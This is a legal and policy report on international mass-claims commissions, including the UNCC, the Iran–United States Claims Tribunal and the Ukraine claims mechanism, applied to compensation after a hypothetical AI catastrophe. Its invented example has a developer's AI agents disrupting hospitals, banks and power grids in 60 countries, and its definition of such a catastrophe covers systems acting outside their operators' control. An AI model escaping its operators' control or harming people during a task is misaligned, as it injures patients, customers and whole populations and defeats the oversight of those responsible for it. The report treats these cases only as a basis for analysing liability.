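# International mass-claims commissions and compensation for a global AI catastrophe

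## What a mass-claims commission is

A mass-claims commission is a body that governments, or the parties to a legal settlement, create to decide a very large number of compensation claims arising from one event or course of events, usually a war, a revolution or a campaign of persecution. The commission receives and checks the claims, sets an amount for each, and usually arranges payment from a fund. Such bodies have been called tribunals, commissions, funds and programmes. *Mass Claims Processes under Public International Law* (Giroud and Moss, 2024) finds no fixed definition in international law, but cites one commentator's suggestion that the claims should number at least in the low thousands.

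The practice goes back to the Jay Treaty of 1794, in which Britain and the United States set up two claims commissions after the American war of independence. One made more than 500 awards over seized merchant ships. The other, on colonial-era debts, failed because the British and American commissioners could not agree on basic questions. Commissions after the First World War decided thousands of claims but became notorious for delay. After 1945 governments mostly preferred lump-sum settlements, in which one state pays another a single sum to end a group of claims and the receiving state divides the money among its nationals. Commissions came back in the 1980s, and Holtzmann (2003), in *Mass Claims Processes*, counted at least ten new ones since 1980 and estimated that they had about 4.5 million claims to resolve.

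Scholars disagree about how broadly to define the term. Brilmayer (2018), in *Understanding "IMCCs"*, reserves it for binding tribunals that deal with violations of international law after a conflict between states, which leaves only three modern examples. That definition excludes the Holocaust-era programmes, in which banks and companies paid. A broader definition is more useful where the respondent (the party that is liable and must pay) may be a company.

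A mass-claims commission identifies issues that many claims share, decides each issue once and applies the answer to the other claims. A court, by contrast, hears each claimant's case on its own evidence and lets the defendant contest every point. The commission's approach sacrifices some accuracy in individual cases. Giroud and Moss describe due process in these bodies as a guarantee for the system as a whole more than for each claim. Some lawyers call the result "rough justice", though others prefer the term "practical justice".

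### Why ordinary courts struggle

A lawsuit now before the English courts illustrates the difficulty of resolving mass claims. The Fundão dam, part of an iron-ore mine in Brazil, collapsed in 2015, killing 19 people and sending toxic mud through villages, fields and rivers. De Paoli and Trivedi (2026), in *Private Credit Investors Clash Over £36 Billion BHP Dam Collapse Litigation*, report more than 600,000 claimants and £36 billion ($48.8 billion) at stake. This is a fairly simple case of mass harm, because one structure failed, the victims live in one country, and one country's law governs the claims.

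The High Court found the mining company BHP liable in November 2025, ten years after the dam collapse in Brazil, but has not yet decided what anyone's loss is worth. The judge, O'Farrell (2026), noted in *Município de Mariana v BHP* that the claimants had put forward no evidence on individual or group damages and that the court had considered none. The damages trial opens in April 2027, according to AFP's *BHP damages trial over Brazil mine disaster to open in 2027* (2026), and closing submissions are scheduled for March 2028, according to Columbia Gorge News. After more than seven years of work, the claimants' lawyers put their costs for the liability stage at £189 million, while BHP's came to £125 million.

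Much of the claimants' bill was for finding and enrolling people. Walk-in centres and call centres cost £44 million, and Brazilian legal teams who enrolled and advised claimants cost another £73 million. O'Farrell called the total "extraordinarily high", refused to count those two items as costs of the liability trial, and set BHP's interim payment at £43 million. The two items come to a little under £200 for each of the 600,000 claimants. Such costs grow with the number of victims, even when the law is simple.

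Claimants also need someone to finance their lawyers. The dam claimants pay nothing unless they win, and then owe success fees that come out of their damages. De Paoli and Trivedi describe two investment firms backing rival legal teams in a contest for control of the case. *Justiça britânica autoriza recurso sobre troca de advogados de atingidos* (Parreiras, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal agreed in November 2026 to consider whether a committee of clients could replace the law firm acting for 442,000 of the victims. Investors finance such a case because the possible award is enormous. They have little reason to finance a few thousand people with small losses in a country where the defendant owns nothing.

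Harm in many countries adds problems that mostly don't arise in the dam case. Each country's courts decide whether they can hear a claim, which law applies and what the loss is worth. A claimant who wins must then enforce the judgment wherever the defendant keeps its assets. A 2019 treaty makes enforcement easier among its members, and HCCH's *Convention of 2 July 2019 on the Recognition and Enforcement* listed 33 contracting parties in May 2025. The United States, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed in March 2022, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments* shows no ratification. A claimant seeking to enforce a judgment from Nairobi or Jakarta there would have to rely on the law of the relevant American state. If the defendant owes more than it has, separate lawsuits favour the claimants who reach judgment first.

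The International Court of Justice can order one state to compensate another, but, as Brilmayer points out, it does not make awards to particular victims.

### The United Nations Compensation Commission

The largest mass-claims commission so far is the United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC), which handled claims for losses from Iraq's invasion and occupation of Kuwait in 1990–91. The UN Security Council had already declared Iraq liable in Resolution 687, and a share of Iraq's oil revenue paid for the awards. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General Pursuant to Paragraph 19 of Security Council Resolution* (1991), which laid out the commission's design, described it as a political organ with an essentially fact-finding task, not a court. The report warned that letting individuals file separately would mean "tens of thousands" of claims and perhaps a decade of work. The commission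 received about 2.69 million claims seeking $352.5 billion, according to the UNCC's *The Claims*.

The UNCC had three organs:

- The Governing Council made policy. Its members were the fifteen states then sitting on the Security Council, but none had a veto. It set the rules on which losses counted and approved every award.
- The Panels of Commissioners examined the claims. There were 19 panels, with experts in law, accountancy, insurance, engineering and environmental damage from more than 30 countries.
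- The secretariat did the daily work of registering claims, checking them and running the fund. At its height it had more than 300 staff, most of them lawyers, accountants and loss adjusters.

Individuals could not apply directly. A submitting entity, normally the claimant's own government, collected and submitted the claims. The secretariat registered and coded them, checked that they met the formal requirements, and grouped similar ones into instalments. A panel then assessed whether each loss was a direct result of the invasion and occupation, whether the claimant had really suffered it, and how much it was worth. The panel sent its recommendations to the Governing Council, whose decision was final. The submitting entity then passed the money on to the claimant.

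The Governing Council sorted claims into six categories, A to F, by type of claimant and size of loss. The results below are from the commission's final report, which Gaffey (2022) sent to the Security Council with the *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council*. The averages are calculated from the report's totals.

| Category | What the claims were for | Successful claims | Awarded ($ million) | Average award |
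|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Having to leave Iraq or Kuwait (fixed sums) | 852,499 | 3,150 | $3,700 |
| B | Serious injury, or the death or injury of a close relative | 3,935 | 13 | $3,400 |
| C | Individual losses up to $100,000 | 672,519 | 5,189 | $7,700 |
| D | Individual losses above $100,000 | 10,673 | 3,520 | $330,000 |
| E | Losses of companies and public enterprises | 3,703 | 26,423 | $7.1 million |
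| F | Losses of governments and international organizations, including environmental damage | 290 | 14,087 | $48.6 million |
| Total | | 1,543,619 | 52,383 | $34,000 |

The United Nations Compensation Commission awarded $52.4 billion to about 1.5 million claimants, roughly 15 per cent of the amount claimed. Gaffey attributes the gap to thorough review, but inflated claims would produce the same gap, and the totals alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

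Individuals made up 99.7 per cent of successful claimants, but companies, public enterprises, governments and international organizations received over three-quarters of the money, on fewer than 4,000 claims. (Their share was 77.7 per cent according to the text of the final report, or 77.3 per cent according to the figures in its table.) Claims submitted by Kuwait were awarded $41.2 billion, nearly four-fifths of the total. Egypt came second with $1.9 billion, about 90 per cent of it in categories A and C.

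Companies and governments had lost oil, buildings and public property on a scale that no migrant worker could match, and the Governing Council put categories A, B and C first in both processing and payment, so these figures don't prove that the commission favoured the powerful. They do show that a commission has two different jobs. Nearly all of its claims are small and alike, and it has to process them without examining each one closely, because that would cost too much. It also has to value a few thousand large claims carefully, because they account for nearly all of the money and a careless valuation could waste hundreds of millions. The UNCC used mass techniques for categories A and C and reviewed the claims in D, E and F individually.

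The United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) finished deciding claims in 2005 and made its last payment in January 2022. Gaffey puts its running costs over the whole period at $426 million, which is 0.81 per cent of the amount awarded, or about $158 for each claim received. This excludes what claimants spent preparing their claims, which the UNCC did not reimburse.

### Other programmes

The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal, which opened in 1981, arbitrates claims arising from the Iranian revolution. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission awarded $161.5 million to Eritrea and $174 million to Ethiopia for violations in their 1998–2000 war, though Giroud and Moss found no sign that either state had paid. Commissions in Bosnia and Kosovo dealt with homes and land that people had lost in the wars of the 1990s. Two tribunals in Switzerland traced the owners of bank accounts dating from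 the Nazi period, the second under a $1.25 billion settlement with Swiss banks. The German Forced Labour Compensation Programme, set up in 2000, paid victims of certain Nazi injustices. The United States government's September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF) compensates people injured in the 2001 attacks and the families of those killed.

The newest body, the International Claims Commission for Ukraine, still needed more states to join in the spring of 2026. Its founding convention needs 25 ratifications. Just Security counted 35 states and the European Union as signatories, and the Kyiv Post's *Ireland Joins First 5 Nations to Ratify Ukraine Claims Commission* reported that Ireland was the fifth country to ratify. By early May, people had filed more than 150,000 claims with the register of damage, which will pass claims to the commission.

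### An AI catastrophe and the example case

No mass-claims commission exists for harm from artificial intelligence. In *Mass Claims Processes*, the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague maintains a list that consists of programmes for the Holocaust and for property in Kosovo. Brilmayer mentions proposals that go beyond war, including commissions for the cholera epidemic that UN peacekeepers brought to Haiti and for damage from climate change.

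"AI catastrophe" here means an event, or a connected series of events, in which AI systems cause death, injury or economic loss in many countries and to too many people for courts to decide each claim individually. The cause may be a malfunction, deliberate misuse, or a system acting outside its operators' control. The term excludes disasters that would leave no working governments or financial system, since compensation needs both.

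The example case is hypothetical, and all its figures are invented. A frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general AI models, has released AI agents: programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents disrupt hospitals, banks and power grids in 60 countries for three weeks. A commission examines the claims and approves these losses:

| Type of claim | Number | Average loss | Total |
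|---|---|---|---|
| Small individual losses | 10 million | $3,000 | $30 billion |
| Deaths | 20,000 | $500,000 | $10 billion |
| Businesses | 100,000 | $1.1 million | $110 billion |
| Governments | 60 | $833 million | $50 billion |
| Total | about 10.1 million | | $200 billion |

The developer can pay $20 billion at once and $3 billion a year for ten years, or $50 billion in all. Before any interest or running costs, that covers 25 cents of each dollar of approved loss, with only 10 cents available at the start. As in the Kuwait claims, individuals file about 99 per cent of the claims, but businesses and governments account for most of the money, here 80 per cent.

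The small claims would be expensive to bring in court. Enrolment in the dam case cost about $260 a person, which is nearly 9 per cent of an average $3,000 loss. At that rate, signing up 10 million people would cost $2.6 billion before anyone had proved a claim. At the UNCC's $158 a claim, a commission could process all 10.1 million claims for about $1.6 billion. The true difference is probably smaller, because the UNCC did much of its work at 1990s prices and governments collected the claims.

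## Settling who is liable before claims open

The Fundão dam claimants needed a long trial to establish that BHP was liable. A mass-claims commission normally starts after someone else has settled who must pay, so it decides only which losses qualify and how much each is worth. The ways of settling liability beforehand differ in whose agreement they need and whom they bind.

| Route | Whose agreement it needs | Whom it binds | Example |
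|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council decision | Nine of fifteen members, with no veto by a permanent member | Every UN member state | Iraq, 1991 |
| General Assembly resolution | Two-thirds of states voting, on important questions | Nobody, because it is a recommendation | Ukraine, 2022 |
| Treaty | Each state that joins | The states that join | Ukraine, 2025 |
| Negotiated settlement | The respondent and whoever represents the victims | The parties, and sometimes the people they represent | Swiss banks |
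| National statute | One legislature | People, companies and assets within that state's reach | VCF, 2001 |

### What Resolution 687 decided

The Security Council adopted Resolution 687 on 3 April 1991, about five weeks after the fighting over Kuwait stopped. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind states when it finds a threat to international peace. *Humanitarian considerations in the work of the United Nations Compensation Commission* (Wooldridge and Elias, 2003) quotes paragraph 16, which reaffirmed that Iraq was "liable under international law for any direct loss, damage" or injury that its unlawful invasion and occupation had caused to other countries' governments, citizens and companies. The paragraph expressly covered environmental damage and the depletion of natural resources, but excluded debts Iraq had run up before 2 August 1990, the day of the invasion.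 Iraq owed foreign lenders and contractors a great deal after its war with Iran in the 1980s, and without the exclusion they might have tried to collect through the commission.

Iraq expressly accepted its liability, as Gaffey records, but it had little choice because the resolution made a formal ceasefire conditional on acceptance. In its letter of 6 April 1991, Iraq complained at length that the terms were unjust before accepting them.

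Paragraph 16 established for every claimant that the invasion was unlawful and that Iraq owed compensation for the direct losses it caused. An Egyptian labourer who had fled Kuwait did not have to prove either point, but did have to show a loss that resulted directly from the invasion. Anyone claiming more than a fixed sum also had to support the amount with evidence. The commission denied most of the money claimed on these remaining grounds. More than 1.1 million claims received no award.

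Gaffey explains that because the Security Council had established Iraq's responsibility and Iraq had accepted it, the UNCC needed no elaborate contest between two sides and could work more like an administrative office. Settling liability first also let the commission start quickly. The Security Council created it on 20 May 1991, 47 days after adopting Resolution 687.

### Whether the Security Council may decide liability

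Nothing in the UN Charter expressly allows the Security Council to find a state liable for damages. The Charter gives the Council primary responsibility for peace and security, and provides that legal disputes should generally go to the International Court of Justice. On a strict reading, paragraph 16 was a judgment by a body that is not a court. Iraq had no hearing before independent judges, and three of the permanent members that voted on its liability (the United States, Britain and France) had just fought a war against it. Bernhard Graefrath, a German international lawyer, made this objection in general terms in *Leave to the Court What Belongs to the Court* (1993), an article about the Council's demands on Libya after the Lockerbie bombing.

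Defenders of the decision rely on Article 41 of the Charter, which allows measures short of armed force and lists only some examples. Making an aggressor pay for the damage can count as a way of restoring peace. In 1995 the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal accepted a similar argument in the Tadić case, holding that the Security Council could create a criminal court even though it had no judicial powers itself. The parallel is incomplete because the Council let that tribunal's judges decide each defendant's guilt, whereas in Resolution 687 it decided liability itself and left the commissioners to deal with the losses.

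David Caron, an American law professor who later served as a UNCC commissioner, asked in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993) why states might reject the Security Council's authority as illegitimate even when it acts within its powers. He identified two grievances, that a few states dominate the Council and that the veto is unfair. He also described a "reverse veto", in which a single permanent member keeps a measure with no end date in force by vetoing any resolution to end it. He suggested writing different voting rules into the original measure.

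The UNCC's Governing Council partly addressed these complaints. Most of its decisions needed nine votes, with no veto. Decisions on ensuring that money reached the fund needed consensus, so any of the fifteen members, permanent or not, could block them. Gaffey notes that the Council adopted all 277 of its decisions by consensus. This suggests that its members, which never included Iraq, were content with how the commission worked.

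The objection about judicial power mattered less in 1991 because nobody seriously disputed the central facts. Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and any court would almost certainly have found the invasion unlawful. An AI catastrophe would probably lead to serious disputes about what happened. In the example case, the developer might argue that criminals had tampered with its agents, or that hospitals and banks had ignored its security advice. A political body that decided such questions without hearing evidence could easily get them wrong.

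### Why Resolution 687 would be hard to repeat

The Security Council could probably treat the example case as a threat to international peace. In 2014 it made that finding about the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which involved no armed attack. But the United States and China, which host the leading AI developers, are both permanent members. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it makes binding decisions under Chapter VII. The developer's home state could therefore veto a finding against itself or its company.

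Another difficulty is finding a legal basis for making a state pay. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, the standard statement of the rules, a state owes reparation for an internationally wrongful act, which is conduct that is attributable to the state and breaches one of its international obligations. The invasion of Kuwait plainly met both conditions, because Iraq's own army carried it out. In the example case, a private company released a product that failed. International law does not normally attribute a company's conduct to its home state, unless the company was exercising governmental authority or acting under the state's instructions, direction or control.

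A claim against the home state would more likely rest on the state's failure to act. The International Court of Justice held in the Corfu Channel case in 1949 that states must not knowingly allow their territory to be used for acts that violate the rights of other states. The harmed countries would have an argument if regulators knew that the agents were likely to disable foreign hospitals and did nothing, but they might have none if nobody expected it, however large the losses.

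Holding the company liable avoids the problem of attribution, but Resolution 687 is no precedent for that, since it names only Iraq. The Security Council does put companies on its sanctions lists, and states must then freeze their assets. A freeze stops the company from using its property but doesn't give any of it to victims. To compensate them, the Security Council would have to order states to collect money from the developer and hand it over. The state best placed to collect it would again be the one with the veto.

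### How Ukraine's supporters worked around a veto

Russia's veto ruled out compensating Ukraine through the Security Council. Just Security's *The International Compensation Mechanism for Ukraine* describes the alternative: a register to collect claims (the only part working), a commission to decide them, and a fund to pay them.

The UN General Assembly provided the political basis on 14 November 2022, when it adopted Resolution ES-11/5 by 94 votes to 14, with 73 abstentions. The Assembly recognized that Russia must make reparation for the injury caused by its wrongful acts, and recommended a register of claims and evidence. The resolution was a recommendation, so it placed Russia under no new obligation.

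The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization that expelled Russia in 2022, established the Register of Damage for Ukraine in May 2023. The Register began taking claims in April 2024. It checks whether a claim meets its criteria and records the evidence, but does not decide what anyone should receive. It opened to companies and the Ukrainian state in April 2026, and all 43 of its categories were open by 30 September. By then, claimants had filed 195,000 claims and the Register had recorded more than 65,000 of them, according to UNN's *Міжнародний Реєстр збитків відкрив для подання всі 43 категорії заяв* (2026). The number filed had reached 210,000 by late November, according to Cunningham's *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (2026).

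The commission itself depends on the *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), which opened for signature in The Hague on 16 December 2025. Article 3 requires the commission to work on the basis that Russia is responsible for all damage from its internationally wrongful acts in or against Ukraine since 24 February 2022. Much as under paragraph 16, claimants do not have to prove that the invasion was unlawful.

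A treaty binds only the states that join it, and Russia has not joined. The members agree to treat the commission's decisions as final for the purposes of its work, but Russia can still deny that it owes anything.

No one else has promised to pay either. Article 21 records an expectation that Russia will fund the awards and exempts every other member from doing so. Claimants cannot enforce an award in a member's courts unless that country's law expressly permits it. Just Security explains that the convention deliberately leaves out Russian state assets frozen in Western financial institutions so that governments can argue about them separately.

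Russia may join at any time if it does the following:

- It must formally accept responsibility for the damage caused by its wrongful acts.
- It must agree to honour the commission's decisions and provide the money for the awards, or "some other amount agreed to by Ukraine".
- It must reimburse the other members for what they have spent on running the commission.

The wording about another amount allows for a lump-sum settlement, in which Ukraine accepts less than the total awarded in exchange for actual payment. Unless the convention ended sooner, Russia would have to give ten years' notice to withdraw, compared with twelve months for other members.

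The convention takes effect only after 25 signatories have ratified it. Those 25 must also account for at least €3,692,150, half of the Register's 2025 budget. The financial condition prevents a group of small contributors from launching a commission they could not afford to run. Three months after both conditions are met, the convention enters into force on the first day of the following month.

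By 1 October 2026, forty countries and the European Union had signed the convention, but only nine of those countries and the EU had ratified it, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026). About ten more countries had told Ukraine that they planned to finish ratifying soon, which would bring the total to roughly 20. Ukrinform's *Бундестаг схвалив участь Німеччини в Міжнародній компенсаційній комісії для України* (2026) reported in mid-October that the parliament of Germany, a large contributor, had passed a law approving the convention. Even if the remaining countries all ratified in December 2026, the convention could not take effect before 1 April 2027.

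Just Security considers the pace remarkable because negotiators produced a signed convention less than four years after the full-scale invasion. That is fair by the standards of treaty-making, but the Security Council took only 47 days in Iraq's case, which shows how long a veto can delay action. ZMINA reports that Mykola Tochytskyi, Ukraine's representative to the Council of Europe, warned that trust in the mechanism will not grow until people see a first payment.

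### What a treaty could do for the example case

The 60 harmed countries could follow Ukraine's route without waiting for the developer's home state. Their votes would make up nearly two-thirds of the 94 that Resolution ES-11/5 received, so they could plausibly pass a General Assembly resolution. It would be worth opening a register early, before hospitals and banks delete the computer logs that show what the agents did. The Ukrainian Register's 2025 budget was only about €7.4 million, although the example case has 48 times as many claims as that Register has received.

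Collecting the money might be easier than it has been for Ukraine, because international law shields much state property from seizure by foreign courts but gives private companies no such immunity. The 60 countries could make the commission's awards enforceable in one another's courts, which the Ukraine convention does not do. They could then pursue the developer's local subsidiaries and the fees that local customers owe it. But most of the developer's assets would probably be in its home country. If that country opened its courts to the awards, its ratification could help victims more than ratification by the other 59 combined.

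Before any accident, states could also write a treaty that creates liability without requiring a wrongful act, as they have done for spacecraft. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space objects cause on the ground, and a state from whose territory a private company launches counts as a launching state. After a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union paid C$3 million. A similar treaty for AI would let victims claim from a state even if no regulator had done anything wrong. It would also expose the United States and China to potentially enormous bills for the conduct of private companies, which gives them good reason not to join.

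### Settlements and national statutes

A respondent may agree to pay without anyone deciding whether it is liable. The Swiss banks did so when they settled claims over Nazi-era accounts. In the Algiers Declarations of 1981, Iran and the United States agreed to send their nationals' claims to a tribunal. A frontier developer facing lawsuits in 60 countries would have strong reasons to negotiate, because a settlement could replace years of uncertainty with a known bill.

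The developer would want an end to all the lawsuits in return for paying, and nobody can promise that on behalf of 60 countries. Suppose the developer offers its full $50 billion, and countries with 90 per cent of the approved losses accept. If claimants in the remaining countries sue separately and collect their $20 billion of losses in full, $30 billion is left for the other $180 billion of losses, and the countries that settled get about 17 cents on the dollar instead of 25. Delay could hurt those countries even more, because the holdouts' $20 billion equals everything the developer can pay at once, and quick judgments could leave the settling countries waiting for the annual instalments.

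The developer could reduce this risk by making its offer conditional on nearly every country accepting, though each country would then have some power to hold up the deal. The developer's home state could help by passing a law that channels all claims into one fund and bars other lawsuits in its courts. The United States Congress took a milder approach when it created the VCF within eleven days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The fund paid victims from public money, whether or not an airline had been negligent. People who chose the fund gave up their right to sue the airlines, so the law also protected the industry.

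For the example case, a statute in the developer's home state would need no treaty or Security Council vote, and it would reach the company and its main assets directly. But most victims would be foreigners who couldn't vote in that country. Its legislators could limit the fund to their own citizens, or cap the developer's payments far below $50 billion to keep an important company in business. Other countries would then have strong reason to let their own courts hear claims and seize the developer's local assets.

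A legislature that wants developers to be liable without fault for the first AI catastrophe has to pass the statute beforehand. If it waits until after the disaster, the company can challenge the law as retroactive, and the challenge could take years.

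## Choosing between a tribunal and an administrative commission

The Security Council had settled Iraq's liability before the UNCC opened. Iran never accepted liability for Americans' losses in its 1979 revolution, and the Iranian and American governments sent those disputes to arbitrators instead. The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal has sat in The Hague since 1981 and still has cases pending.

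### The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal

Militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran on 4 November 1979 and held 52 Americans until January 1981. Ten days after the seizure, the United States froze the Iranian assets under its jurisdiction. American companies that had lost property or contracts in the revolution sued Iran in American courts, and judges attached Iranian assets, setting them aside to satisfy possible judgments.

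Algeria mediated between Iran and the United States. The *Declaration of the Government of the Democratic and Popular Republic of Algeria* (1981) and a companion declaration on claims, together known as the Algiers Declarations, set out the terms. Iran would free the hostages, and the United States would return Iran's assets, cancel the attachments, end the lawsuits and let the claims go to binding arbitration. Iran agreed to arbitrate while the United States controlled about $10 billion of Iranian money, some of which went directly to repaying American banks.

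Each government appoints three of the nine arbitrators, and those six choose the other three. Most claims go to a chamber of three, which the tribunal selects by lot. The full tribunal decides disputes between the two governments and important questions that the chambers refer to it.

The tribunal can hear private claims over debts, contracts, expropriations and other measures affecting property. It can also hear the two governments' contract claims against each other and their disputes about what the declarations mean. The hostages could not claim for their captivity, and nobody could claim for injuries caused by revolutionary crowds unless the government was responsible. Private claimants had until 19 January 1982 to file. *International Claims Commissions as Reparations* (Giorgetti, 2025) counts almost 4,000 cases: 2,884 claims of less than $250,000, 961 larger ones, 75 contract claims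 between the governments and 33 disputes over the declarations.

The declarations did not establish that Iran was liable. Each claimant had to prove that Iran, or a body it controlled, had broken a contract or taken property, and Iran could bring a counterclaim arising from the same deal. In 1987 the tribunal reached opposite results on claims by two Americans, Kenneth Yeager and Alfred Short, who had both left Iran in February 1979. Yeager won compensation because Revolutionary Guards had forced him out, but Short lost because he had left amid general hostility that the tribunal could not attribute to the new government. The UNCC, by contrast, made more than 850,000 awards to people who had left Iraq or Kuwait, without determining who had driven each of them out.

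American claimants eventually won more than $2.5 billion. Most of the remaining claims are Iran's against the United States, many of them over military equipment that the Shah's government had bought. Their exact value isn't public, but Smyth (2026), in *Hague Tribunal Claims Could Be Iran's Last Bargaining Chip*, says it is believed to be in the tens of billions of dollars. The tribunal heard the largest case in 2019 and was still deliberating in February 2026. One case that Iran filed in 1981 has six parts and an American counterclaim, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016). The tribunal also keeps receiving new cases, because disputes about the declarations have no filing deadline. Doughty Street Chambers' *Case A-34* describes a claim that Iran has reportedly filed over American military operations since early 2025.

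### The security account

The Algiers Declarations also dealt with payment. In August 1981, a Dutch bank put $1 billion of Iran's returned money into a security account that could be used only for claims against Iran. Whenever the balance fell below $500 million, Iran had to restore it to that level, until the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award.

Iran replenished the account for years, but stopped after some large awards reduced the balance to $253.6 million on 5 November 1992. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) sets out the argument that followed. Iran said that the account existed to pay awards, that it had paid all of them, and that the two private claims still pending sought no more than $62 million before interest. It added that no state had ever had to give such a guarantee in international litigation, and that the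 United States had given none in return. The United States replied that the text required a balance of $500 million whatever the remaining claims were worth, and that the account gave Iran a reason to keep cooperating until the last award.

The tribunal agreed with the United States in December 2000, more than seven years after the claim was filed. It did not order payment, because it expected Iran to comply, but Iran did not. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004) formally requested payment, acknowledged that the tribunal had no power to enforce its decisions, and refused to suspend Iran's own claims in the meantime.

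The guarantee still mostly worked. Iran's representative told the tribunal in 2003 that no private American claim remained unpaid. Since the awards totaled more than $2.5 billion and the account had started with $1 billion, over half the money must have come from Iran's later deposits and interest. But the United States had secured the first $1 billion before Iran got its assets back, whereas later deposits depended on Iran's willingness to make them. A commission dealing with an AI company would have even more reason to collect money early, because a company can go bankrupt.

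### Why the small claims ended in a lump sum

Each government had to present its own nationals' claims of less than $250,000, but the declarations provided no simpler way of deciding them. These claims went to the same nine arbitrators as disputes worth many millions. More than eight years after the filing deadline, over four-fifths of the small claims were still unresolved.

In May 1990 Iran and the United States settled the small claims together. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Award on Agreed Terms* (1990) recorded a payment of $105 million from the security account for these claims and some old American government loans to Iran. Boustany's *U.S., Iran Sign Deal to Settle Some Claims* reported that the deal would let negotiators concentrate on the large disputes. Five years earlier, Congress had passed a law allowing a domestic agency, the Foreign Claims Settlement Commission,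 to divide any lump sum. The State Department gave $50 million to the small claimants and kept $55 million for the government's loans, according to the Commission's *Completed Programs*.

The Foreign Claims Settlement Commission closed 3,066 claims in less than five years, or about 650 a year, including some that claimants had filed late or withdrawn from the tribunal. Its *Final Report on the Iran Claims Program* (2014) lists 1,066 awards, 1,422 denials and 578 dismissals. The commission dismissed claims when claimants dropped them or could not be found. It sent each claimant a proposed decision, which became final after thirty days if the claimant did not object.

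That is roughly ten times the tribunal's pace on large claims, but the comparison overstates the agency's advantage. Small claims are usually simpler, and Iran had no reason to contest them because it had already paid. Still, the lack of an opponent is a benefit of the lump sum itself. The tribunal had too little capacity for even 2,884 small claims, because each could turn into a full dispute between two hostile governments.

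Claimants bore the risk that their government had settled for too little. The agency found that the successful ones were owed $41.6 million plus $45.0 million in interest. The fund, which had grown to $57.8 million through investment, paid the principal in full but only 35 per cent of the interest, so they received about two-thirds of the total. Twenty-two of them sued the United States for the rest and lost.

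### How the UNCC decided claims

The UNCC's procedure was inquisitorial, meaning the commission investigated claims itself instead of choosing between two sides' cases. Its staff could ask claimants for more documents, and outside experts inspected some sites. Every quarter the secretariat reported the main legal and factual issues to Iraq and to the claimants' governments, which could comment on the larger claims.

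According to Gaffey, a panel used the first instalment of similar claims to settle the issues they shared and to work out a standard method of valuation. For later instalments, it mostly had to check the evidence and calculate the amounts. The panels produced 179 reports, which covered an average of about 15,000 claims each.

Panels were expected to finish an instalment within six months. They could take twelve months for unusually large or complex claims, and eighteen if the Governing Council agreed. These limits applied to each instalment, not to a claimant's total wait. The environmental claims team did not begin its formal review until 2000, and the last decisions came in 2005.

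| | Iran–United States Claims Tribunal | UNCC |
|---|---|---|
| Caseload | Almost 4,000 claims | About 2.69 million claims |
| Duration | 1981 to the present | 1991 to 2005 for decisions; last payment in 2022 |
| Running costs | Iran and the United States pay half each | $426 million (0.81 per cent of awards), paid from Iraq's oil money |
| Hearings | Normal in contested cases | Rare, at the panel's discretion |
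| Finality | Binding, and enforceable in other countries' courts if their law allows | No appeal once the Governing Council had approved an award |

The $426 million excludes governments' costs of collecting claims and distributing the money. To cover these, governments could deduct up to 1.5 per cent of awards in categories A to C and 3 per cent in D to F. If every government had charged the maximum, the fees would have come to about $1.4 billion, more than three times the UNCC's own costs. Together, the fees and the UNCC's costs would have been 3.6 per cent of the awards, which is still a modest share.

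### The example case at the tribunal's pace

In early 1995 about 150 of the tribunal's 961 large claims were still pending, according to the Department of Justice. The tribunal had therefore closed roughly 810 in thirteen years, or 62 a year, which is about 21 a year for each of its three chambers.

At 62 claims a year, the example case's 10.1 million claims would take the tribunal about 163,000 years. If it heard only the 100,060 claims from businesses and governments, it would still need about 1,600 years. To finish those in ten years, it would need some 480 chambers with more than 1,400 arbitrators.

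This estimate assumes that an AI claim would take as much work as a contract dispute with Iran. It might take less, because the same agents failed in the same three weeks, and a few early rulings could persuade the developer to settle similar claims. But the figure of 62 includes claims that the parties settled or withdrew, so the arbitrators decided fewer. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the business and government claims would take 160 years.

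The UNCC's procedures would also be too slow. It had to review claims in categories D, E and F individually, and it made 14,666 awards in them from 1991 to 2005, or about 1,050 a year. At that rate, the example case's business and government claims would take 95 years. The UNCC's actual pace was faster because it also rejected some claims in those categories, but even at twice the calculated rate, the example case's claims would take almost 50 years. A commission for the example case would have to use mass methods for most businesses as well as for individuals.

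### Precedent and consent against speed and reach

A tribunal has advantages when the law is unsettled, because its arbitrators hear opposing arguments and publish reasons that others can test and reuse. Yeager's claim was small, but the International Law Commission later cited the award in explaining when a state is responsible for the acts of people who are not formally its officials. Courts would face similar uncertainty about AI agents, because they have little law on whether a developer must pay for what its agent did after a criminal altered the agent's instructions. A carefully argued decision could guide insurers and legislators as well as the victims.

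An administrative commission can also publish its reasons. The UNCC's panel reports are public and briefly explain their recommendations, and later panels followed the reasoning of earlier ones. But no opponent with full access to the evidence tested the claims, as one would before a tribunal. That mattered less for a migrant worker's departure claim than it would in a dispute over why a power grid failed.

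An administrative commission cannot easily replace the consent on which a tribunal is based. Iran chose a third of the arbitrators on the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal and still takes part after more than four decades of hostility, partly because it has claims of its own to win. A developer that helped choose the decision-makers would find it harder to dismiss an unfavourable result as political. However, needing consent can limit which claims are heard. Iran and the United States agreed to arbitrate only certain property and contract claims between themselves and each other's nationals, and they excluded the hostages' claims. The UNCC took claims from 113 submitting entities for deaths, injuries, lost wages and environmental damage, because the Security Council did not need to bargain with Iraq over each type.

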